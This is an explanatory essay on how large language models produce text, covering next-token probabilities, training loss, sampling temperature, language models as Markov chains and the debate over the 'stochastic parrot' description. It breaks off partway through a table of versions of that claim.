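# Is a language model's output a random copy or a statistical average of its training text?

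## How a language model produces text

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in a piece of text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. People explaining them to outsiders often describe the output as either a randomly assembled copy of the training text or a statistical average of it. How well either description fits depends on the details of the procedure, most of which a single example can show.

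### From text to probabilities

Language models process and produce text as tokens. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space, and each model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026, *The Token Not Taken*). *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a simplified example with a vocabulary of four words. Given the text "So long and thanks for", the model assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". These probabilities form the next-token distribution. A real model's distribution has the same form but covers a much larger vocabulary, and most of its probabilities are tiny.

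To get there, the network turns each token of the text into a list of numbers, a vector, and passes the vectors through many layers. In each layer an operation with the name attention lets every position take in information from earlier positions, in the form of a weighted average of their vectors. Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy case with the text "refund order please", in which the last position takes 31% of its new content from "refund", 44% from "order" and 25% from itself. After the final layer the network compares the vector at the last position with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary, and a close match gives a high score. In the four-word example the scores are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. A last step, softmax, exponentiates the scores and divides each by the total, so that they become probabilities. (The averaging inside attention is of internal vectors. It does not by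 itself make the output an average of anybody's writing.)

The network can take into account only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. This limit is 2,048 tokens in the Pythia models, a family of small research models, and tens of thousands or more in modern commercial models.

### What pretraining pushes towards

The weights start out as random numbers. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a program runs the model over an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and at every position compares the model's distribution with the token that came next. It computes the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. If the training text continues with "all", as the title of Douglas Adams's novel does, the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it continues with "that" instead, the loss is 2.53. The loss is zero when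 the probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so a model that gives almost no probability to a token that then appears receives a very large loss.

The program lowers this penalty by stochastic gradient descent. It computes the average loss on a small batch of text, works out which direction to move each weight to reduce the loss, moves each weight slightly in that direction, and repeats the process on the next batch.

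Log loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the training text. Suppose a phrase occurs 100 times in that text, followed by "all" 60 times and "the" 40 times. A model that gives these words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has an average loss of 0.67. Shifting the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1 raises the average to 0.98, because each of the 40 cases of "the" now has a loss of 2.3. Izzo (2026) states the general result in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*. If a network could represent any function, it would reach the lowest possible loss by giving each token a probability equal to the number of times it follows the context, divided by the number of times the context occurs. Izzo describes a table of these ratios as a fully "memorized" model of the data.

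The table would be nearly useless for generating text, because it has no entry for a context that never occurred, and almost no long context has occurred before. Wolfram (2023) calculates in *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?* that 40,000 common English words make 1.6 billion possible pairs, and that the possible 20-word sequences outnumber the particles in the universe. Even a much larger training text would include only a tiny fraction of these sequences. The network therefore has to estimate probabilities for contexts that weren't in its training text, using what it learned from those that were.

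Izzo measured how closely trained networks match the table in contexts where it has an entry, using Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, whose training text is public. The measure was total variation distance, which runs from 0 (the two distributions are identical) to 1 (they have no overlap). For a fifth of the sample, the match was almost perfect, with a distance of at most 0.0056. The best matches were mostly templates, code and markup that occur many times and allow one continuation. The worst were contexts that occur once or twice. For example, the fragment "there are some pretty serious challenges, like" occurs once, so the table gives its single continuation a probability of 1. The 12-billion-weight model spread its probability over many tokens, which is sensible for a sentence that could continue in many ways, but this put it at a distance of 1.00 from the table. More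 surprisingly, the models also fitted the frequencies badly in very common contexts with many real continuations, even though they had plenty of data.

The fifth does not measure the share of ordinary text that a model has memorized, because Izzo balanced the sample across short and long, rare and frequent contexts, all taken from the training text. The models are also small by today's standards.

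### The writing loop

The model produces only a probability distribution over the next token. A second, much simpler program, the decoder, picks one token from that distribution. The system appends the token to the context and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating these steps until the decoder picks a special token that marks the end. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, if the decoder first picks "all", the context becomes "So long and thanks for all", and the most likely next token is "the", with a probability of 0.77.

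A model answers questions the same way. Given a text that asks who wrote *The Origin of Species* and stops where the answer should begin, a good model gives "Charles" a high probability. Once "Charles" is in the context, it gives "Darwin" a high probability. Because each chosen token becomes part of the next input, one unlikely token early on can change all the text that follows.

### Where chance comes in

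The word "random" in "random copy" could refer to either of two things, and they have little to do with each other.

Training involves chance, because the starting weights and the order of the batches are both random, but this seems to have little effect on which model comes out. *PolyPythias* (2025) presents nine new training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with a different random seed each time. Apart from a few outliers, training took a very similar course. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) finds that changing only the starting weights, or only the order of the data, preserves the broad pattern of which kinds of text contribute most and least at each stage. Izzo compared the models' predictions and found that, at 70 million weights, two runs differed from each other more, on average, than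 the model differed from the table of counts, but at the two larger sizes the runs were closer to each other than to the table. This suggests that chance matters less as models grow, though it is limited evidence about models thousands of times larger. In any case, the weights are fixed once training ends.

Chance also enters during sampling, when the decoder draws a token according to the model's probabilities. The model computes those probabilities by ordinary arithmetic, which under controlled conditions gives the same result every time for fixed weights and a fixed context. In practice, the software divides the range from 0 to 1 among the tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so that "all" occupies 0 to 0.44, "the" 0.44 to 0.77, "your" 0.77 to 0.92, and "that" the rest. It then generates a pseudo-random number. If the number is 0.60, the next token is "the", and the same number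 would pick "the" every time. Hydari and Iqbal therefore consider it imprecise to call such a model inherently stochastic, or random, because the same network runs equally well with a decoder that draws no random numbers.

### Temperature

Most decoders can reshape the distribution before the draw with a setting called temperature, T. Jurafsky and Martin divide the scores by T before the softmax step. *Characterizing Tradeoffs in Language Model Decoding with Informational Interpretations* (2023) gives an equivalent rule for the probabilities, which raises each one to the power 1/T and then rescales them so they sum to 1.

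new pᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) ÷ (p₁^(1/T) + p₂^(1/T) + … )

At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2. Squaring the four probabilities gives 0.194, 0.109, 0.023 and 0.006, and dividing by their sum gives roughly 0.58, 0.33, 0.07 and 0.02. Jurafsky and Martin's own figures, which start from the scores and so differ slightly in the second decimal, cover a wider range:

| Next token | T = 0.1 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 10 | T = 100 |
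|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| the | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| your | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| that | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

The ranking never changes. No temperature can make "that" likelier than "all"; it can only alter how often the lower-ranked tokens turn up.

At T = 0 the formula would require dividing by zero, so software that accepts the value takes the most likely token every time, which is called greedy decoding. This removes the random choice but leaves the model's weights, its scores and the 0.44 for "all" unchanged. That is a problem for the argument that a model knows nothing because its words are chosen at random, since a setting outside the network can hardly have added knowledge by turning the randomness off.

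Some randomness is useful because greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive, as both Wolfram and Jurafsky and Martin report. But plain sampling at T = 1 occasionally picks an odd token that spoils the sentence, because there are thousands of such tokens and their small probabilities add up. Engineers reduce this risk by lowering the temperature and by excluding the least likely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9 in the example, top-p sampling removes "that" and redistributes its 0.08 probability among the other three tokens.

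Even at temperature zero, commercial services can give different answers to the same question. Willison (2025) relays an explanation from the company Thinking Machines Lab that the number of requests a server processes together varies with its load, which slightly alters the arithmetic. Some newer models do not let customers set the temperature. A user in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, quotes an error message indicating that only the default value of 1 is allowed, and Claude 5 Sonnet ignores the setting, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*.

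### What post-training adds

After pretraining alone, a model continues text, and it may well continue a question with another question. Post-training changes what the model tends to write. In instruction tuning, developers keep training it with the same log loss on a collection of instructions and good responses. In preference alignment, people mark the better of two responses to the same text, and developers adjust the weights so that the model produces the better kind more often. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a question about how to embezzle money, where the accepted response is a refusal and the rejected one begins with fake expense reports. Developers may also reward answers that a program can check, for instance in mathematics or coding. Post-training matters for the two comparisons because the target is no longer a table of counts from the pretraining text. After preference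 alignment, a probability of 0.44 for "all" need not be an estimate of how often people wrote "all".

### Two descriptions, three questions

According to the copying description, famously phrased as "stochastic parrot", a model strings together pieces of its training text, choosing each next piece by chance. According to the averaging description, it blends what many people wrote into something like their mean. The philosopher Regina Rini and the writer Ted Chiang have each expressed a version of this idea. The two descriptions are in some tension, because an average of millions of writers lacks the particular source that a copy has.

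Arguments over both descriptions often treat three separate questions as one. One is whether a stretch of output occurs in the training text, whole or in pieces. In Stanford's lecture notes *Generative models for text*, the complaint that a model "just memorized the training data" means that a copy of the output exists somewhere in that text. Anyone with access to the text can check this by searching it.

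The model's probabilities might reflect the pooled habits of everyone who wrote the training text, a much narrower range of habits, or a pattern that no group of writers would produce. Which of these is true also has to be measured, and the answer depends on the temperature and post-training as well as the training text.

Searching the training text or measuring probabilities doesn't directly show whether the model knows anything or means anything by what it writes. An actor may understand all of a speech he recites word for word, and choosing words by rolling dice can produce a sentence that nobody ever wrote, without any meaning behind it. A probability of 0.44 for "all" leaves open whether the network has stored the title of a novel, has learned something about how people say thank you, or both.

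## Whether a language model is a Markov chain

People often describe language models to outsiders as Markov chains, usually to play down what the models do. A Markov chain is a random process whose next step depends only on its present state. In the popular version, the state is the last word or two, and a program picks the next word according to how often each candidate came next in some source text. A mathematical result shows that any standard language model is a Markov chain, but its states are entire contexts, which can be thousands of tokens long. The argument that models know nothing because they are Markov chains assumes that they work like the popular version, which the mathematical result doesn't show.

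### Chains built by counting

The Russian mathematician Andrei Markov applied his chains to text in 1913. He took the first 20,000 letters of Pushkin's verse novel *Eugene Onegin* and sorted them into vowels and consonants. About 43% of the letters were vowels, but the share was 13% after a vowel and 66% after a consonant. Knowing whether one letter is a vowel therefore helps a good deal in predicting whether the next one is.

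Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, used the same idea in 1948 to produce text. He opened a book at random and wrote down a word, turned to another page, read until he found that word again, and wrote down the word after it. Then he repeated the search with the new word. One of his results begins "the head and in frontal attack on an English writer". Neighbouring words fit together, but the sentence as a whole doesn't make sense. In 1984 programmers at Bell Labs used a program of this kind to post on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, under the name Mark V. Shaney. The program collected three-word sequences from other people's posts and chose each new word from those that had followed the previous two. Some readers thought an eccentric person was writing the posts.

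A source of two clauses is enough to see what such a program does. Take "the cat sat on the mat; the cat ate", and build a chain that remembers one word and stops where a clause stops:

| Present word | What can follow, with its probability |
|---|---|
| the | cat 2/3, mat 1/3 |
| cat | sat 1/2, ate 1/2 |
| sat | on 1 |
| on | the 1 |
| mat | stop 1 |
| ate | stop 1 |

Starting from "sat", the chain must continue with "on the". The next word then depends only on "the", so it is "cat" two times in three, although in the source "sat on the" leads only to "mat". The chain produces "sat on the cat ate" with a probability of 1 × 1 × 2/3 × 1/2, or one third. Every pair of neighbouring words in that phrase occurs in the source, but the whole phrase does not. So even this very crude chain recombines its source text rather than purely copying it.

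If the chain chooses each word based on the previous two, it no longer produces anything new. "On the" can be followed only by "mat", and a chain that starts from "the cat" can produce only "the cat sat on the mat" or "the cat ate". With a source this small, the chain copies more when it takes more of the preceding words into account.

The general version is the n-gram model, which calculates the next word's probability from the same ratio of counts as Izzo's table, but uses only the last n − 1 words of the context. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) traces this model to Shannon and puts the largest practical n at 4 or 5, because most longer sequences never appear in the training text. A long-standing partial remedy is backoff, which drops the earliest word and tries again whenever a sequence has no count. Given "London is the biggest city in", a 3-gram model uses only "city in", so "London"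 has no influence on which country comes next. Large tables are also hard to store. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) puts the size of a full 5-gram table for a text of 1.4 trillion tokens at 28 terabytes.

### Whole contexts as states

*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2025) gives the formal result. For a model with a vocabulary of T tokens and a context window of K tokens, every possible text of one to K tokens is a state. At each step the process adds a token, and the model supplies the probabilities. In the example from Jurafsky and Martin, the chain moves from "So long and thanks for" to "So long and thanks for all" with a probability of 0.44. The probability of moving to "The weather is nice" is zero, because that isn't the old text with one token added. Once the text fills the window, each new token pushes out the oldest one.

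This is a Markov chain because the model's weights are fixed and the next-token distribution depends only on the text in the window, which is the present state. *Transformers as Markov processes*, a blog post that gives an informal proof, points out that the kind of chain depends on what counts as a state. The model is an ordinary Markov chain if the states are whole strings, but a chain of order K if they are single tokens, where K is the number of tokens the window can hold.

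With a vocabulary of T tokens and a window of K tokens, the chain has T + T² + … + T^K = T(T^K − 1)/(T − 1) states. For a vocabulary of two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three, that is 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. From the state 01, the chain can go to 010 or 011. The state 011 already fills the window, so the chain drops the initial 0 and goes to 110 or 111. Each state has two possible next states, so only 28 of the 14 × 14 = 196 transition probabilities are nonzero.

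Zekri and colleagues built this chain with a real network. They generated a sequence of 40 digits in which each digit is 0 if the three before it add up to an even number and 1 otherwise. They then trained a small GPT-like model on the sequence and recorded its probabilities for each of the 14 contexts. A sequence that obeys this rule cannot visit every state. From 011 it continues 0, 0, 1, 1 and then repeats, visiting only four of the eight three-digit states, and the other possible loops are shorter still. A table of counts from any such sequence would therefore have blank rows, whereas the trained network computes a distribution for any context it receives.

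For a full-sized model, counting transitions in the training text would leave nearly all of the table blank. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, trained on about 5 × 10¹¹ tokens, and Zekri and colleagues put the number of non-zero transitions in its chain at about 10⁹⁶³². Each training token is an example of at most one transition, so counting could fill at most about one entry in 10⁹⁶²⁰. GPT-3 also couldn't store the table in its 175 billion weights, so it computes a row when given the context.

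Most of those contexts are gibberish that nobody will ever type, so the ratio is less dramatic than it sounds. But most ordinary long contexts are new too, and the equivalence doesn't explain how a model gets sensible probabilities for them. It would hold even if those probabilities were absurd.

### What happens in the long run

Much of the theory of Markov chains concerns their long-run behaviour. Under fairly mild conditions, a chain that runs forever ends up spending a fixed share of its time in each state, and these shares, the stationary distribution, are the same whatever state it started from. Zekri and colleagues prove that a language model's chain has exactly one stationary distribution. The softmax step never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so in K steps any full window can turn into any other, however improbable that is. (Top-k and top-p sampling do set probabilities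 to zero, and with them the proof need not apply.)

This could sound deflating, as if every conversation were drifting towards the same endpoint regardless of the question. The trouble is the time it takes. Zekri and colleagues show that after n steps the probability of being in any given state differs from its long-run value by at most

(1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1)

where ε is the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in K steps, and the brackets round n/K down to a whole number. From any full window there are T^K possible destinations, whose probabilities add up to 1, so ε cannot be larger than 1/T^K. For GPT-3 that is about 10^−9628. The actual convergence may be faster than the formula guarantees, but for any text that a person could wait for, the formula guarantees practically nothing.

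A simpler reason why the stationary distribution is a poor guide to ordinary use is that it gives zero probability to every text shorter than the window. The text only gets longer until the window is full, so the chain never returns to these shorter states. A conversation that ends before the window is full passes only through such states.

Zekri and colleagues suggest that reaching the stationary distribution should send a model into a loop of repetitions, a fault that users of many models have seen. Their own toy model fits this badly, because repetition is mainly a problem at low temperatures, where the toy model converged most slowly. It converged in 30 steps at a temperature of 2 and in 300 at a temperature of 1, but had not converged after a million at 0.2. The even-or-odd rule suggests why. At a low temperature the chain almost always follows the rule, so it keeps circling in the loop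 where it began, and its behaviour continues to depend on the starting point. At a high temperature it often breaks the rule and jumps between loops, so the starting point soon stops mattering. In this example, then, looping goes with slow convergence. Their other suggestion, that a higher temperature makes the prompt's influence fade sooner, holds up better, as it fits with the incoherent text that very high temperatures produce.

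### How far counts can predict a model's choices

A model could still behave much like a counting chain, even though nobody filled in its table by counting. Researchers have tested this in several ways, mostly on small models whose training text is available.

Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, trained a transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) with 160 million weights on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. He tried to match its predictions with rules based on counts. Each rule takes up to seven of the latest tokens and keeps each one, ignores it or replaces it with a wildcard, then looks up what follows the resulting pattern in the training text. There are 378 rules for seven tokens. For "Roxy loved to", for example, the best-matching rule replaced the name with a wildcard. Both the rule and the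 model made "play" the most likely next word, although the story continued with "climb".

On stories outside the training text, the best rule and the model had the same top choice 78% of the time. For every token, Nguyen picked the best of the 378 rules after seeing the model's own distribution. When he instead used one fixed procedure, backoff from seven tokens, the agreement was 56.7%. He calls his rules descriptions rather than explanations because they can't be used to predict which rule will fit next. For a larger model trained on Wikipedia, the agreement was 68% with the rules picked afterwards. Nguyen also thinks the best models clearly go well beyond such rules, and gives the example of a request for a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics.

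Liu and colleagues removed the limit on n. Their program finds the longest ending of the current context that occurs anywhere in a text of 360 billion tokens, and predicts the next token from what followed it there. It correctly predicted 47% of the tokens in documents written by people, compared with 29% for a 5-gram model. When the matching ending was at least 15 tokens long, it was right more than 75% of the time. The method is good at finishing common phrases and words like "hippopotamus", but poor at recalling facts. These percentages measure how well counts predict human writing, not a model's choices. For text that neural models had generated by greedy decoding, Liu and colleagues found that agreement with the longest match rose slightly with model size.

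Later work with short sequences shows the opposite trend. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared 1,418 snapshots of models from different points in training with counts from the models' own training text. The models' probabilities first followed word frequency most closely, then the frequency of word pairs, and so on up to sequences of five words. As each model came to follow longer sequences more closely, it followed shorter ones less, and this shift was greater in larger models. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) reports a similar decline for 5-gram scores from Wikipedia. Their rank correlation with the model's probabilities (1 means an identical ordering) was 0.57 for a Pythia model with 70 million weights and 0.44 for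 one with 2.8 billion. The two trends are compatible if larger models make more use of distant context, because their predictions would then agree more with long matches and less with five-word counts.

Michaelov and colleagues also report that word frequency, n-gram probability and similarity of meaning between a word and its context together account for up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities that models give to words. This is weaker support for the popular comparison than it seems. The 98% is the maximum over a large set of snapshots, many from early in training, so it may not hold for a finished model. N-gram models also don't use similarity of meaning. And because most of the variation across a hundred thousand words is between common words and rare ones, a formula can predict the probabilities well overall and still often get the model's top choice wrong.

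Speculative decoding, a technique for speeding up text generation, provides a rough test for more recent models. A fast draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model accepts or rejects them. *Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality* (2026) reports that Qwen and Llama models accepted proposals from n-gram drafts much less often than proposals from small neural networks. The n-gram drafts still gave a competitive overall speedup because they took so little compute to run.

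*What's in a Tree?* (Das, Cagnetta and colleagues, 2026) measured how well counting methods and neural networks predict the next token of TinyStories from the same amount of context, up to 32 tokens. The transformers reached a lower loss than every counting method. Transformers of different designs also converged on nearly the same loss, which suggests that they were close to the lowest possible with that much context. Because the context was equal, the transformers' advantage came not from a longer memory but from better estimates for contexts with few counts or none. A transformer with a 32-token window is formally an n-gram model, because it predicts from a fixed number of preceding tokens, but it doesn't get its probabilities by looking up how often each sequence occurred.

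A transformer takes some of the statistics it uses from its prompt rather than its training text. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that a two-layer transformer can search its prompt for earlier occurrences of the last few tokens and predict from what followed them. Zekri and colleagues tested something similar on full-sized models. They generated random three-state Markov chains that the models had not seen in training. They then fed long runs of the resulting digits to several open models and compared the models' probabilities with the true ones. The newer models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2B, improved with the length of the run roughly as the theory predicted, but the older Llama 2 models' error did not follow that pattern. Mark V. Shaney could not learn from a prompt in this way, because its table came entirely from old posts and a new prompt could not change it.

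All this evidence comes from open models, mostly small ones. The developers of the largest commercial models don't publish their training text, so outsiders cannot count the word sequences in it. The results support only the conclusion that short-range counts account for a good part of what small models predict on simple text, and for less as the models grow.

### From "Markov chain" to "knows nothing"

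The argument that language models know nothing has two premises: language models are Markov chains, and Markov chains know nothing. The argument is valid as long as "Markov chain" means the same thing in both premises.

A language model is a Markov chain if its state can be the entire context. But in this sense so is any system with a finite memory and fixed rules, because its next state depends only on what is in its memory now. A pocket calculator is a Markov chain whose probabilities are all 0 or 1. So is a chess program that plays against itself, if the state includes both the position and the program's working memory. Perhaps neither knows anything, but the fact that they are Markov chains isn't enough to show it. The state can include a record of the past, and the rules for moving to the next state can contain anything the system has learned.

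If Markov chains are like Mark V. Shaney, it's plausible that they know nothing. That program has only a list of word sequences and how often each one came up, and it's hard to see what in the list would amount to knowing anything about cats or mats. But a language model isn't a chain of this kind, as the GPT-3 numbers and the comparison by Das and colleagues both show. Neither of the two senses of "Markov chain" makes both premises believable.

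Evidence can decide whether a language model is close enough to a counting chain for the difference not to matter. The current evidence that it is close enough is a 56.7% agreement between a counting chain and a small language model on children's stories, and the fit to short sequences gets worse as models get larger.

A better reply is that the Markov description leaves out how a system arrives at its probabilities. Suppose somebody wrote out all 10^9632 transition probabilities and produced text by looking them up. This lookup table would be the same Markov chain as GPT-3, with the same output, although the network arrives at its probabilities in a completely different way. Many people would say that the table knows nothing. (The philosopher Ned Block used a similar machine in 1981 to argue that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour.) If knowledge does depend on how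 a system works, calling GPT-3 a Markov chain can't settle whether it knows anything, because the description is the same for the network and the table. If only behaviour matters, the description still doesn't settle the question, because we have to check whether the probable answers are the correct ones.

Defenders of language models sometimes go to the other extreme and deny that the models are Markovian at all. A Markov chain, they say, records how often tokens follow one another, whereas a transformer learns internal representations that carry over to new text. This seems to contradict Zekri and colleagues, but the two claims are mostly about different things. The denial is about chains of tokens with counted frequencies, and the theorem covers chains of contexts with probabilities from any source whatever. The denial does go wrong if it means that the internal representations put a model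 beyond the reach of the theorem. The network computes them from the text in its window, so they contain no record of the past that this text doesn't already determine. (Whether they amount to knowledge is another matter.)

The theorem's one real consequence is that a token that has dropped out of the window can no longer directly affect the output. *Transformers as Markov processes* cites a remark by the statistician Cosma Shalizi that a machine with finitely many states can produce some languages that no Markov chain of finite order can. A standard example is a random string of 0s and 1s in which every unbroken run of 1s has an even length. A 0 may come next only if the current run is even, but if the run is longer than the window, the window contains only 1s and doesn't show whether the run is odd or even. A machine that kept a single extra bit, flipping it at every 1, would never make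 a mistake. Recurrent networks, an older design that carries an internal vector forward from token to token, can in principle keep such a bit, and Zekri and colleagues exclude them from their result. The theorem limits how far back a model can reach, but it has no bearing on whether the model has any knowledge of what is still in the window or of what it learned in training.

Many current systems give a model tools to save notes to a file, search the web, or run a program and read the result. The text in the window then no longer determines what comes next, because the same request to open a file will lead to different text if the file is different. The model and its files together still form a finite Markov chain, provided that the state includes the files and the storage is finite. If the storage can grow without limit, there are infinitely many states, and the finite table of Zekri and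 colleagues no longer describes the system. A Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a general-purpose computer, has the same structure, with a fixed, finite set of rules and an unlimited tape to write on. Web pages and users also change for reasons unrelated to the model, so the transition probabilities of the combined system aren't fixed unless the state includes the outside world.

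## What the stochastic parrot comparison claims

The linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell gave the copying description its famous name in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). Most of the paper is about harm: the energy that training uses, the prejudices in web text, and the lack of anyone accountable for what a model writes. A single sentence defines a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training text, using probabilities of how the forms combine, "without any reference to meaning". Just before this, the paper says that no communicative intention, model of the world or model of the reader's state of mind lies behind the text.

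These claims don't have to be true together. For example, a weather program models part of the world without intending to communicate anything, and a person can copy out a poem in a language she can't read.

### The 2021 passage, claim by claim

A linguistic form is a word or phrase considered apart from its meaning. Whether a model stitches together forms from its training text depends on how long the pieces have to be, which Bender and colleagues don't specify. If one token is enough, the claim is trivially true, since a model can only write tokens in its vocabulary. If a piece has to be a paragraph, the claim amounts to verbatim copying, which the paper discusses elsewhere as a separate risk because people had extracted personal information from models.

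"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" contrasts n-gram models with transformers, whose text can seem coherent over whole paragraphs. Its example is a long answer by GPT-3 about the leader of the Wagner group, a Russian mercenary company, and the answer stays on topic. So the common complaint that the paper mistakes a transformer for a small Markov chain, such as Mark V. Shaney, is unfair, although its word "stitching" would describe such a chain well.

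"Haphazardly" is harder to defend, since the only random step in writing is the decoder's draw, which greedy decoding leaves out. Bender made a stronger claim in a lecture, where *The Student Life*'s "Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'" quotes her as saying that correct output is correct "just by chance" and comparing a model to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that shows a stock answer when someone shakes it. But a good model isn't right by chance in the way the toy is. The toy's answers have nothing to do with the questions, so shuffling them among the questions would, on average, leave as many correct as before. Shuffling a good model's answers to a hundred factual questions would make nearly all of them wrong, because "Charles Darwin" might now answer a question about the boiling point of water. Bender may mean that nothing in the writing loop checks whether a sentence is true, so true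 and false sentences are produced in the same way. That is a fair description of pretraining followed by sampling, but it is less fair to a model whose post-training rewarded answers that a program had checked.

The argument for "without any reference to meaning" is that a language pairs forms with meanings, and the training text supplies only the forms. (Bender and a colleague had defended this argument a year earlier with a thought experiment about an octopus.) The premise is about what goes into training, so it doesn't settle what training builds inside the network or whether the output means something to the people who read it.

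Bender and colleagues are mainly concerned here with how people read the output. They recount the case of a Palestinian man who posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook. Translation software turned this into "hurt them" in English and "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him. The translation lost his meaning but was fluent enough for the police to read into it an intention that nobody had. This danger exists regardless of how much the software understands.

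"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" gives one reason for claiming that a language model has no intention to communicate, no model of the world and no model of the reader. The training text never included sharing thoughts with a listener, and the machine can't share thoughts either. If true, this counts against an intention to communicate and perhaps against a model of the reader, but it has little bearing on a model of the world. Records of chess games don't include sharing thoughts with a listener either, but a network that learns to predict the next move might well have to keep track of where the pieces are. Whether language models do something similar depends on what happens inside the network.

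Salvaggio (2026), an artist and writer who has often defended the paper, has trouble with parts of this passage. Salvaggio points out that much of the web consists of people sharing thoughts with a listener, at least on the surface, and that the training text leaves out the intention behind the words. Salvaggio found the claim about the reader's state of mind hardest to accept, because companies use human feedback to fit their models' text to an imagined reader. ChatGPT, which made this kind of post-training famous, came out the year after the paper.

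In a footnote, Bender and colleagues consider systems that steer a model towards certain topics or styles. They deny that steering amounts to intention, and propose telling the two apart by asking whether the system, or the organization that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of the text. This test is odd because an anonymous liar has intentions but no accountability, and a manufacturer can accept liability for a pocket calculator without giving it intentions.

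### What the authors said in 2026

The parrot comparison was in use before 2021. In *Philosophers On GPT-3 (updated with replies by GPT-3)*, a symposium from July 2020, Regina Rini wrote of a "statistical parrot" that blends in online, imagining a time when people no longer bother to check whether they are talking to a human or to software. In the same symposium, Justin Khoo used the comparison to make a different point. He argued that bots speak only as parrots do, because they don't aim to share thoughts, and concluded that free-speech protections don't cover their output. Bender names Rini's phrase as a precursor to "stochastic parrot", along with Russell's "randomized parrots".

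In May 2026 Bender responded to misconceptions about the phrase. She calls it a description, not a hypothesis. She takes it from the English verb "to parrot", which means to repeat without understanding, so the abilities of actual parrots are irrelevant. She also says that the output is usually a remix of the training text. This weakens the claim that the model repeats, so the comparison depends mostly on the claim that it doesn't understand, which no search of the training text can confirm.

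Mitchell had published her own clarification in March. Language models are not designed for verbatim playback, she writes. They parrot smaller spans of text, according to how probable each is as a continuation. She finds chance both in training, through stochastic gradient descent, and in generation. (The first kind matters little to the output, if the repeated training runs of the Pythia models are any guide.)

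She also applies the phrase only to language models, not to the AI systems that contain them. A commercial assistant may combine a model with a search engine, a calculator, filters and stored notes, and Mitchell doesn't consider such a system a stochastic parrot. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and denies that "artificial intelligence" refers to any coherent set of technologies, so she has her own reason to talk about language models instead. The restriction is reasonable, but it makes the phrase less useful in everyday arguments, which are mostly about the assistants. Salvaggio would reply that the model itself hasn't changed. If an assistant looks up whether a train has left, the model receives the answer as more text and responds to it as it would to any prompt. That's true of the model, but the user now gets an answer that changes when the train leaves.

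### Whether a metaphor can be wrong

Only the last two words of the 2021 sentence are a metaphor. The rest is a literal account of what a language model does, and readers can ask whether each part is true. Defenders sometimes reply to new evidence that a metaphor needs no refutation, and Bender's remark that the phrase is a description suggests the same. But a description can be wrong, as "Glass is a slow-flowing liquid" is. Salvaggio, in a talk defending the paper, called the phrase a technical description, and technical descriptions have to be accurate.

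The stochastic parrot metaphor can mislead, even though a metaphor can't be true or false. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, call metaphors in general helpful shortcuts that are also "seductive", because they create an impression of understanding. They criticize words such as "reasoning" and "hallucinating". They quote the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who in 1976 advised researchers who had named part of a program UNDERSTAND to call it G0034 instead and see whether anyone still believed that it understood. The same test can be applied to the word "parrot", by calling the model G0034 and seeing whether the evidence still persuades anyone that it repeats its training text.

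There is some evidence that the phrase misleads. El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026) introduces Bender to Spanish readers by explaining the parrot as a system that has learned to repeat whatever is most probable and understands nothing. Even this friendly interview describes remixing text as repeating it.

Mitchell's account of the phrase's purpose is easier to defend. She says it was meant to name the error of concluding that models must be intelligent because they produce fluent language, which people associate with intelligence. Bender makes a related point in the interview, that readers imagine a mind behind the text because there is one when people write. Both are right that fluency alone proves very little. But this doesn't show that models lack intelligence, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion. The claim that models don't understand still needs separate evidence.

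### Seven claims under one label

Part of the confusion comes from people using "stochastic parrot" for different objections. In 2026, AI policy researcher David Manheim distinguished seven of them. The right-hand column of the table roughly follows his assessments.

| Version | What it says of language models | Could evidence refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Markovian | They only follow transitions between words, learned from the training text | Yes |
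| Unreasoning | They lack the internal operations that make up reasoning | Only if the critic specifies the operations |
| Optimization artifact | Their apparent skill is a surface pattern that will collapse on unfamiliar problems | Yes |
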